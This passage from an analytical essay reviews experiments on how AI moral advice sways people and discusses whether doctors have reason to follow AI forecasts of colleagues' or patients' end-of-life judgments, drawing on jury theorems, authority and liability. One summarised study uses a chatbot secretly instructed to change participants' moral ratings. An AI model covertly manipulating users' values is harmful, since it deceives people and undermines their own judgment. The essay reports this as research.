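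In the third study, all 663 participants received selfish advice, but the reasons given for it varied. One group read sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The last group read nonsense, including a warning that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The advice moved answers about 10 points towards the selfish option when it came with sensible reasons and about 7 points when it came with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The advice with nonsense reasons moved answers 7 points away from the selfish option.

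Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. This fits all three studies, but the third has another possible explanation. The restatement of the laptop dilemma ended with the chance to sell for $300, so it may have drawn attention to the money without presenting it as a reason. Most adults could also have thought of the sensible reasons themselves. Reasons that included new information, such as a fact about the patient that the doctor had overlooked, might have more influence.

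A smaller experiment from Moscow suggests, by contrast, that giving reasons increases an AI's influence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people a series of trolley-style dilemmas. Except in a control group, participants heard other answers before giving their own. Some were on a video call with six people working for the researchers, four of whom always answered before the participant. Others heard a robotic voice, presented as an AI, which either just answered or added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On the crucial questions, the answers went against ordinary moral opinion. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI influenced people about as much as the human majority did when it gave reasoning, and less when it didn't.

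This could be reconciled with Landes and colleagues' account if people distrust an answer that sounds wrong, and a reason might remove that distrust. In interviews, participants who had heard the answers without reasons tended to think that the AI was badly trained. But most people also think it wrong to push the stranger off the bridge, and Krügel and colleagues' participants were persuaded to approve of it by ChatGPT's advice even without an argument.

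The Moscow result is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from "predicted" answers and treated closeness as conformity. But they took the predictions from the control group, which had heard nobody else. If the predictions were that group's answers, closeness would suggest independence instead. The researchers also report no test of whether any group's answers differed from the control group's.

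Another of their results, which does not depend on this measure, compares the answers participants gave aloud with those they wrote on a private form. The two differed in 56% of cases in the group with the human majority, but in 3% or fewer in the groups with an AI. People apparently went along with the human majority partly to avoid standing out, and then wrote down what they really thought. Any influence the AI had seems to have changed people's own judgments.

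A BAIT forecast combines features of both situations. It reports a majority, but the majority is not in the room, and no colleague hears what the doctor decides. She may feel less pressure to pretend to agree, though the pressure could return if she later has to defend her decision at a meeting.

### Whether the change lasts

A doctor who changes her mind about one patient might keep the new view for the next. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the acts, they then talked with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they talked with a chatbot about something else. They rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about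 two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot argued towards the middle of the nine-point scale if someone's first rating was above or below it, and picked a direction at random if the rating was exactly in the middle. When it argued for a stricter view, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later they were 4.7. When it argued for a more lenient view, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings of the other acts stayed at about 5.4.

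This design makes it hard to separate persuasion from chance. People's moral answers vary from day to day, as the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues showed. A person who gives an unusually low rating today will tend to give a higher one next time, even if nobody talks to her. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce the same pattern as a chatbot that pushes high and low ratings towards the middle. The comparison acts don't rule out this explanation, because their average rating was already near the middle, but Teng and colleagues write that an additional analysis does. Picking the direction at random for every act would have been a simpler safeguard.

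Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings was not significant, so it is safer to say that the change had not faded. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. But someone could notice the attempt and still find that chatbot no more convincing than the other.

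*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a German doctoral dissertation, also provides evidence that advice can change a judgment someone has already made. In the last of its four studies, participants decided a set of dilemmas, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. They stuck to their decisions much less often when the advice opposed them.

In Wolff's first study, on nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to respect a moral prohibition made participants more likely to respect it, but utilitarian advice, which favoured the better overall outcome, had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Krügel and colleagues, in which 63% to 78% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after receiving advice to do so. The dilemmas and samples differed, and the effect of utilitarian advice may depend more on the case. In everyday dilemmas, both selfish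 and altruistic advice influenced Wolff's participants. None of the four studies found a meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers.

### How distrust and influence coexist

People say they don't want moral advice from AI. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human.

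The experiments show that people can be influenced by an adviser they distrust. This is probably because people rating an adviser think about what it is like in general and how it might do next time, while people reading its advice on a dilemma have only one recommendation to consider. If it sounds reasonable, they may accept it without thinking about where it came from. Landes and colleagues' participants did this with AdviceAI shortly after it had given them absurd answers.

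Some people may also accept advice because they are afraid of being wrong. In two studies with 1,925 participants, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced some but not all decisions, about as much as an expert's advice did. Participants who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence. Their trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced them.

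Once people have followed advice, they may find ways to justify doing so. In Krügel and colleagues' later experiment, among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a human. Yet they rated the same advice as more plausible, perhaps because they could not justify following it by appealing to the adviser's authority.

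Distrust is therefore a poor safeguard, especially if people don't notice that they have changed their minds. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports a survey in which nearly 400 German anaesthetists and internists described the opportunities and risks they saw in using AI to predict patients' wishes. Only three thought that it introduced no new risks. Such wariness might lead a hospital not to buy a tool, but doctors who used one might still be swayed by it.

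The source mattered a great deal in Chan and colleagues' result. This may be because people can judge advice about a laptop by its content when the situation is familiar, but have less to go on when they read a statement about their own hidden values, so they pay more attention to who produced it. A BAIT forecast may be closer to the statement about values, because a bare figure of 9% contains no argument and gets almost all its weight from the doctors it describes. If so, people may not follow human and AI forecasts equally, as they do with advice, and the named source could matter more than it did in most of these experiments.

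### Doctors, relatives and real forecasts

The participants in these experiments were nearly all laypeople judging invented cases, and no one's life depended on their answers. Experienced doctors might be harder to influence, since they have often thought about such decisions before and will have to face the family afterwards. But clinicians in the sepsis and hotline experiments did change their choices in response to AI suggestions, although those cases were also invented and the AI did not predict anyone's moral judgment.

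A forecast could have less influence on a doctor than advice, because nobody is telling the doctor what to do. It could also have more, because it combines expert authority with the influence of a majority view, and the experiments tested these separately. None of them varied the size of the majority, so they can't show whether a 60% majority would have any effect or whether a 97% majority would have much more.

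Searches of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which clinicians or patients' relatives saw a moral forecast and researchers measured its effect on their judgments. The searches were not exhaustive, but the more recent literature also mostly describes such tools as future possibilities. Thoral and colleagues have yet to report how doctors respond to their tool. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) still describes the language model that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes as a proposal.

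Marchegiani's objection to that proposal suggests why relatives would be an important group to study. Marchegiani argues that if a patient's messages and posts contain evidence of what she wanted, her family can read them directly, and that if they don't, the model will produce something plausible based at best on what similar people want. A daughter who has never discussed life support with her mother could easily mistake this for her mother's view. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than relatives do. Unlike a doctor, the daughter has probably never made such a decision before, and she may be as glad of a way out as Krügel and colleagues' participants were in the bridge dilemma.

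## When a user would have good reason to follow the forecast

Someone who follows moral advice mainly out of relief may still be right to follow it. A forecast is normative by right if it gives the user a good reason to follow it, and philosophers have several arguments that could show that it does. The simplest is that the forecast on the intensive care doctor's screen draws on the choices of 36 people, while she is only one.

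### Eleven judges against one

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic version of this argument, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing correctly. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows.

If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

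P(majority right) = sum over k = 6 to 11 of [C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k)] ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives the majority about a 25% chance of being right. A majority magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong, so the theorem supports following the majority only if its members are usually right.

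The size of the majority matters too. If the two options seem equally likely to be correct before the vote, each vote from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of that judge's option by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Opposing votes cancel out. A six-to-five vote leaves one net vote, so the majority has a 60% chance of being right. A ten-to-one vote leaves nine, so the odds are 1.5^9, or about 38 to 1, a 97% chance. Ten out of eleven is 91%, which is also the share of Amsterdam doctors who would not simply continue treatment in the example on their screen. A doctor who accepted Condorcet's assumptions could therefore be very confident that the majority was right.

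### Why doctors make the same mistakes

She should not assume that people's votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because voters are all influenced by things like shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even the heat in the room.

The Amsterdam doctors work in two hospitals and probably had much the same training. They may also influence one another, since Thoral and colleagues cite a network study suggesting that colleagues have at least a modest effect on doctors' end-of-life decisions. Doctors elsewhere share strong views about dying, too. In a survey of 1,157 doctors, reported by the Brussels university VUB in *Over half of doctors surveyed would consider assisted dying*, fewer than 1% considered mechanical ventilation a good option for themselves if they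 had advanced cancer or Alzheimer's disease. These doctors may well be right about their own deaths. But if such views affect how they treat patients who feel differently, many doctors will make the same mistake.

The choice experiment adds another common cause, because every doctor judged from the same twelve facts. If the form leaves out the most important fact about a patient, the omission misleads all of them.

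A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the shared influences are helpful in three quarters of cases, and each doctor is right 70% of the time in those cases. In the other quarter, the influences are misleading and each doctor is right 30% of the time. On average, each doctor is still right 60% of the time.

| Number of doctors | Majority right if independent | Majority right with shared influences |
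|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 35 | 89% | 75% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 75% |

When voters share influences, a ten-to-one majority is right 75% of the time, compared with 97% when they don't. A majority that large shows that the influences are strong, but not whether they are misleading in this case.

Copying has a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which people sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose doctors who are right 60% of the time on their own copy their head of department one time in six. When the head is wrong, each doctor is right only 5/6 × 60% = 50% of the time. If they copy more often than that, the majority of even a huge group will usually be wrong when the head is. A forecast could play the head's role if doctors got used to consulting it before taking part in the next choice experiment.

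Dietrich and Spiekermann present a version of the theorem that allows for common causes, in which larger groups still do better as long as people are more often competent than incompetent. In the model above, the majority of a group of 11 doctors is right 71% of the time and a single doctor 60%, so the argument from numbers still holds, but is weaker.

However, this compares the majority with one typical member of the expert pool who sees the same facts. The user has also examined the patient and talked to the family. If that makes her right 80% of the time, following the forecast will make her decisions worse. Nobody knows whether she is right 60% or 80% of the time, or how often the pool is right.

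### What the doctors would have to be right about

All these percentages assume that one option is correct and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that its correctness doesn't depend on how the group votes. If "the right decision" just meant "what most intensive care doctors would choose", the majority would be right by definition. An accurate forecast would then settle every case, but only because we had already assumed, by defining "right" that way, that doctors ought to follow their colleagues.

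But the theorem does not require controversial claims about objective moral truth. According to the encyclopedia, it is enough for a society to have constructed its moral standards before the group votes. "Right" could also mean "what this patient would have wanted", which is a factual matter. However, doctors who are good at judging a patient's chances of survival may be bad at guessing a stranger's wishes, so anyone using the theorem has to decide what the doctors are supposed to be competent at.

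There is a general argument that people cannot be wrong most of the time for long, because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note, someone who realises they are usually wrong can reverse all their judgments. This works for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. But doctors who withdraw life support never find out whether it was right, so a shared moral mistake could last for decades.

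When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. An accurate forecast of doctors' judgments in 1961 would have predicted strong support for withholding the diagnosis, which most doctors now consider wrong.

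Users would have more reason to follow the forecast if the judgments were first corrected, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. They draw on ideal observer theory, which asks what an informed, rational and impartial person would disapprove of. In the version they rely on, such a person's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong, not what makes it wrong. This seems plausible, and it gives some support to a forecast that successfully corrects for ignorance and bias. It gives much less to the Amsterdam forecast, which doesn't correct the doctors' choices.

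### Learning that colleagues disagree

A doctor who learns that most of her colleagues disagree with her might have a reason to doubt herself, even if nobody can say how reliable the majority is. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

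The same argument for the doctor would be:

1. Her colleagues are about as good at these decisions as she is.
2. Most of them would decide differently about this patient.
3. Apart from her own reasoning about the case, she has no reason to think that the mistake is theirs.
4. Therefore, she should be less confident in her decision.

The third premise sets her own reasoning aside because otherwise she could dismiss anyone who disagreed with her simply for disagreeing.

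If the forecast is accurate, the fact that none of the 36 doctors has judged this patient does little to weaken the second premise. Someone who learned that a friend would get $45 if they did the sum should worry almost as much as someone whose friend had already done it and got $45.

The third premise is more open to doubt, because the doctor often knows something that her colleagues did not. The Groningen team that chose comfort care for the baby weighing under 500 grams knew of complications that the forecast had hardly taken into account, so the forecast gave them little reason to doubt themselves. A doctor has more reason to doubt her judgment if she can't name any such fact and has weighed the same things as her colleagues but reached a different answer.

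The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that how well someone reasoned should also count. If the friend who got $43 did the sum correctly, the numbers on the bill support that answer, whatever the other friend thinks. This is true, but it doesn't help a tired doctor much, because poor reasoning can feel just like good reasoning to the person doing it.

Moral disagreements are also often broader than disagreements about sums. Adam Elga argues that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about so many related questions that they don't regard each other as equally good judges of abortion. A doctor whose religion forbids withdrawing treatment might say the same about her secular colleagues. This reasoning would let her disregard the forecast, but it would also let anyone with sufficiently unusual views ignore everyone else.

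If the argument works, it gives the doctor a reason to be less sure, which is different from a reason to follow the majority. The friends at the restaurant should do the sum again, and the doctor could likewise examine the patient again, call a colleague or choose the trial week. A doctor who is about to withdraw treatment probably has more reason to check than one who is about to continue, because death is irreversible. But checking can prolong the patient's suffering.

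### Whether a forecast can have authority

A doctor who treats the forecast as evidence still has to weigh it against everything else she knows. An authority is supposed to spare people some of that weighing. If the law requires people to drive on the left, they should do so without considering each time whether the right side might be better.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained when authority is legitimate in what he called the service conception: an authority is there to help people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that it clearly includes:

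- **Normal justification:** people act better on the reasons that apply to them if they follow the authority than if they try to work out what to do themselves.
- **Independence:** acting on the right reasons matters more in this case than deciding for oneself.
- **Dependence:** the authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.

If an authority meets these conditions, its directive replaces the reasons it was based on. Raz calls this pre-emption.

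The independence condition is probably the easiest for the Amsterdam forecast to meet. Raz includes it because people partly create their lives by making their own choices, and this is sometimes more important than choosing well. But the doctor is not deciding about her own life, and it would be strange to let a patient get worse treatment so that the doctor could have the satisfaction of deciding without help.

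The forecast only partly meets the dependence condition. The doctors in the experiment were presumably trying to respond to good medical and moral reasons, but only to those the form could express, and the weights don't show what those reasons were.

Normal justification is the hardest condition to establish. It would require evidence that doctors make better decisions when they follow the forecast, and so a way to tell which decisions are better. The Groningen study's comparison with past decisions can't provide that. The condition might also hold for some users and not others. A forecast could help a trainee on her first night shift but hinder an experienced colleague.

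Raz later added, in *The Problem of Authority*, that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises the theory for this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* and doubts that people can have such knowledge. Kirby finds that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must also believe that the authority is legitimate. If the knowability requirement stands, the forecast fails it for now, because doctors have no record of its moral accuracy to consult.

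Pre-emption does contain a useful warning against double counting. The forecast already takes the patient's age into account, so a doctor who reads that 9% would continue and then thinks "and he is 85, too" is counting his age twice. It makes more sense for her to treat the forecast as one weighing of the twelve facts and then ask what other facts should change it, which doesn't require her to obey the forecast.

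### Expertise without a right to give orders

Even if the forecast met all the conditions, it might lack authority because it isn't an instruction. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) discusses an example that the philosopher Stephen Darwall used against Raz. Darwall imagines that he would save for retirement more sensibly if he did whatever a financial expert told him. This seems to satisfy normal justification, yet the expert can only advise him and has no right to his obedience.

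Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, meaning authority over what people do. In his view, she has epistemic authority, meaning that people have good reason to believe her. Once Darwall believes her about which fund is best, she no longer knows better than he does, and he has nothing left to obey. *The Role of Authority* objects to Raz more generally, arguing that being able to play a useful role is not enough to give anyone authority.

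A reliable forecast would at most be like the financial expert's advice. It could give a doctor good reason to believe that withdrawing treatment was right, but the doctor would not wrong anyone merely by ignoring it. A hospital could order its doctors to follow the forecast, but any authority behind that order would belong to the hospital.

Raz allows that directives can do more than pass on expertise. They can coordinate people, as traffic laws do, or draw a precise line where the reasons support only a vague one. Medical futility may be such a case. Thoral and colleagues note that it has no uniform definition, and that withdrawal of treatment varies significantly between European regions. If several cut-offs are equally reasonable, a department has a good reason to agree on one, so that a patient's survival doesn't depend on who is on duty. A forecast could be a convenient way to draw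 that line.

Consistency among doctors seems to be the best argument for giving a forecast something like authority, but the argument works only if the doctors have agreed to use the forecast. If only one doctor follows it, treatment doesn't become more consistent. Patients also gain little from consistent treatment if the forecast draws the line outside the reasonable range, because every doctor will then make the same mistake.

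### What is wrong with taking someone's word for it

Even if the forecast were reliable and the doctor had good reason to believe it, many philosophers would be uneasy if she withdrew life support only because of the figure, since this would be moral deference.

Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) starts from how odd it seems to hold a moral belief only because someone else told you it was true. A man who believes that eating meat is wrong, and whose only reason is that a friend told him, seems much stranger than one who believes on a friend's word that a restaurant is closed. This is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts, because some people should then know those facts better than others and be worth listening to.

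In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills suggests that someone who defers may know that an act is wrong without understanding why. Understanding includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases. A doctor who only defers couldn't tell the patient's son why treatment should stop, or work out whether it should still stop if the patient's lungs improved. The colours in the Amsterdam tool would show her that the patient's age counted heavily, but not why it should.

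Robert Howell is more concerned about character. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), he imagines an app that answers moral questions. Its users might always do the right thing, but their new beliefs could remain cut off from their feelings, motives and other beliefs. A person who helps a neighbour because the app recommends it isn't yet kind.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people sometimes owe it to others to defer. He imagines having repeatedly supported wars he later came to consider unjust, while a friend opposed them from the start. When the next war comes, his friend's judgment is more likely to be right than his. If he relies on his own judgment anyway, he puts other people at greater risk of being seriously wronged for the sake of his own moral understanding.

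This argument is powerful in medicine because the patient bears the risk. A doctor who insisted on calculating the dose of a dangerous drug herself, even though the pharmacist made fewer mistakes, would have her priorities wrong. Hills and Howell are probably right that something is missing when a doctor defers on a moral question, but a patient might reasonably care more about getting the right treatment than about his doctor's moral development.

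But Enoch's argument depends on knowing who is more reliable. He has a record of past wars to go by, and the pharmacist's doses can be checked. The doctor has no comparable record for the forecast, but she may sometimes have good evidence about her own reliability. A transplant surgeon who has just woken up at 3 a.m., or who has grown fond of one of the patients, knows that his judgment is worse than usual. The forecast doesn't need to be very good to beat his judgment then, and if he can't wait or call a colleague, Enoch's argument might well favour following it.

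### Being told and being shown

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) apply this debate to AI advisers. They distinguish deference from inspiration. A woman defers to a friend if she takes his word that it is raining, whereas he inspires her, in their sense, if he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself. They worry that people who defer to an AI will be no better at moral decisions when it is unavailable, and argue that AI advisers should inspire people instead.

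Another advantage of inspiration is that its source doesn't have to be reliable. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague who knows nothing about the statistics in her paper jokes that she has messed them up. The joke makes her think, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a forecast of unknown accuracy could make a doctor look again at a patient's lungs. If she then decides to stop treatment, her reason is the state of the lungs rather than the 9%.

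This avoids most of the problems with authority, but the forecast has then only drawn her attention to a reason she already had, so it has not become a moral standard. A bare percentage doesn't even do that very well, because it doesn't show which reason she should consider.

*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) raises a similar worry, that such assistants may lead people to form beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. Its main example is Flora, who isn't sure whether to eat meat. Before she refuses her grandmother's chicken, an assistant could remind her to think about how her grandmother will feel. Flora can see for herself why that matters, but if the assistant told her that 91% of people like her would eat the chicken, she would have to guess why that mattered.

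### Forecasts of what the patient would choose

So far, the forecast has mattered only as evidence about what is right or as a way to coordinate. A user has a more direct reason to follow a patient preference predictor, because it estimates what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting this from the preferences of similar patients. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions.

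These tools attract interest partly because relatives often misjudge which treatments a patient would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. A predictor could therefore be useful without being extremely accurate, as long as it did better than relatives.

The two kinds of forecast would differ even if both were perfect. If a doctor learned for certain that 91% of her colleagues would not continue treatment, she could still sensibly ask whether they were right, as a doctor in 1961 could have asked about hiding a cancer diagnosis. If she learned for certain that the patient would have refused further treatment, she might think the choice unwise, but in most circumstances she would no longer have to ask whether to respect it. Better accuracy therefore removes the main doubt about relying on a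 forecast of the patient's choice, but not the main doubt about relying on a forecast of colleagues' judgments.

The authority in the second case comes from the patient's right to decide about his own body. The prediction is only evidence of how he would have used that right, much like a friend's memory of what he once said. It would be wrong to use even a perfect predictor on a patient who is awake and able to decide. The doctor has to ask him, because he has a right to make the choice, not just to get the outcome he would have chosen.

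Evidence about a patient can also be of the wrong kind. Nathaniel Sharadin objects that a prediction from similar patients relies on "naked" statistics, like convicting a man of theft because most people at the scene were thieves. Even if 80% of people of a patient's age and sex would refuse a ventilator, that is little evidence of what he in particular would want. Earp and colleagues' version partly answers this because it uses the patient's own writing, but Marchegiani's objection still applies if the patient never wrote anything relevant.

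Whose decision it is also matters for advisers that model their users. A user choosing a restaurant for herself has good reason to listen to the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu propose, because it applies her own principles. A surgeon in a transplant clinic has much weaker reason to listen to it, because the patients waiting for a kidney never accepted the surgeon's principles, however consistently the software applies them.

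Patients' authority is also limited. They can refuse treatment, but they generally can't require doctors to provide treatment that is futile by professional standards. A forecast of colleagues' judgments can help somewhat in deciding which treatments are futile, and a forecast of the patient's wishes can help in choosing among the remaining options. The Groningen teams take these two questions in that order when they advise parents.

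The Amsterdam tool combines both questions in one sum, in which the patient's or family's view of disability is one of twelve facts. For the invented 70-year-old who would most likely find disability unacceptable, the model still predicts that 23% of doctors would not yet withdraw treatment. This may be reasonable, since "most likely unacceptable" is not a refusal. But if the patient had clearly refused further intensive care, his doctor's colleagues should not weigh that refusal against the other facts, and the percentage who would continue anyway would give his doctor no reason to continue.

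## How accountability can make the forecast binding

A doctor can believe, with good reason, that a forecast is wrong and still follow it because she expects trouble if she doesn't. The forecast is then normative by expectation, even if it hasn't changed her moral judgment. This can happen without anyone ordering her to follow it, because it is enough that someone may later ask why she didn't.

### Following a forecast one doesn't believe

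Suppose the Amsterdam tool estimates that 9% of colleagues would continue life support for a man of 85, and the software saves that figure in his record. His doctor continues because he seems more alert than yesterday. Seven weeks later he dies, after much suffering. His daughter asks why the hospital put him through it, and a manager reviewing the case finds the 9% estimate. The doctor can say only that he had seemed more alert, which nobody else wrote down.

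If she had withdrawn treatment, he would still have died, but she could have told the daughter that 91% of her colleagues would not have continued either. Some of the 91% would have chosen a trial week, but the daughter is unlikely to know that. When the next such patient seems more alert, the doctor may withdraw treatment anyway because she has learned that a percentage is easier to defend than an impression, even if she trusts the tool no more than before.

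Some evidence supports parts of this story, though it comes from other fields of medicine. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on patients' scans. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one doctor asked of AI recommendations, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Grayson Baird, who studies how jurors judge radiologists, describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that patients are worse off, because radiologists who are afraid to disagree order more tests.

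In radiology, a later scan can show that the AI was wrong and the radiologist was right to ignore it. No comparable evidence can appear after a doctor withdraws life support, so mistakes from following a BAIT forecast are harder to see than mistakes from ignoring it. This makes following the forecast even safer for the doctor.

### A shortcut through medical futility

The shortest legal route from forecast to obligation runs through the professional standard. Dutch law permits doctors to withdraw treatment that they consider futile, and Thoral and colleagues note that in many places the professional standard determines what counts as futile. Someone could then argue as follows:

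1. Treatment is futile if it is futile by the professional standard.
2. The professional standard is what competent doctors would do.
3. The tool measures what competent doctors would do.
4. Therefore, the tool measures whether treatment is futile.

A hospital lawyer or an anxious department head might draw this conclusion, though Thoral and colleagues don't. If it were true, a doctor who continued despite the 9% would be giving treatment that her profession considered futile.

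The second premise is too simple. Many guidelines recommend that doctors make decisions about futility in discussion with other professions and the family. The standard therefore covers how doctors reach a decision as well as which option they choose. A doctor who withdrew treatment based on the forecast, without talking to the nurses or the daughter, could fall short of the standard even if most of her colleagues would also have withdrawn it.

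Courts also have their own ways of establishing the standard. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that US courts traditionally ask whether a doctor used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Each side calls experts to describe normal practice, and the jury decides whom to believe. Some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do, which lets them find that a common practice was careless. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the matter.

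A percentage based on twelve facts is a poor substitute for an expert witness, who can read the patient's whole record, say which facts would have changed her advice, and answer hostile questions. The percentage also measures how many specialists would have made the decision, whereas Tobia and colleagues asked their mock jurors whether a reasonable physician *could* have made it. English courts have taken a similar view since the Bolam case of 1957, when the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors disagree. A decision that 9% of specialists would make may well pass that test.

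The third premise fails for the Amsterdam tool because of who took part. Even if 36 doctors drawn at random from the whole profession had judged this very patient, and three of them (8%) had wanted to continue, the true share in the profession could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The model can narrow that range by using answers about other patients, but only if its assumptions hold. The actual 36 were volunteers from two hospitals in one city. Thoral and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to smaller or non-teaching hospitals, let alone to other countries.

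However, the forecast could become a better measure of the standard simply because doctors follow it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* discusses the possibility that AI becomes part of the standard of care, so that doctors risk liability for ignoring it. This could happen with BAIT even if no court approved the tool. If enough doctors followed its forecasts to protect themselves, an honest expert witness who described normal practice would be describing the tool's output. The choices of 36 people would then be the profession's custom, and even a doctor who had never used the tool would be judged by that custom.

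### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Legal scholars used to worry about the opposite problem, that doctors would avoid AI advice when it departed from standard care, which malpractice law favours. In 2020 Tobia and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions for misunderstanding the story or failing other checks.

Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where a higher rating means less blame.

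Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German laypeople and with doctors from four German university hospitals. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
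| US laypeople, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article gives the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics imply about 6.07.)

In 2020, agreement with the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68. Jurors apparently cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether she had followed normal practice. By 2023, the figures for Americans had fallen to 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the overall pattern held, but the penalty for contradicting the AI was only about a third of its 2020 size. People may have become more sceptical of AI, or the difference may come from changes in the sample and the wording.

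The Netherlands has no juries, so the German doctors are probably the best guide to how an Amsterdam doctor would be judged. They were generally lenient, and the AI's agreement clearly changed their ratings only when the doctor they were judging had given the unusual dose. If Dutch experts think similarly, a forecast would matter most to a doctor whose decision already looked odd. That doctor is also the one most likely to need protection for a minority view.

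### How much a disagreement can cost

In radiology, the penalty for disagreeing looks larger. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 laypeople to judge radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

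A doctor can sometimes protect herself by following the AI even when departing from it would be better for the patient. Tobia and colleagues point out that her legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of liability if harm occurs. Suppose a bad outcome leads to blame 50% of the time if she agreed with the AI and 75% of the time if she didn't. If following the AI carries a 30% chance of harm, her risk of blame is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. If departing from it would reduce the chance of harm to 25%, she should depart for the patient's sake, but her own risk would rise to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. She would be no worse off only if departing reduced the chance of harm to 20% or less.

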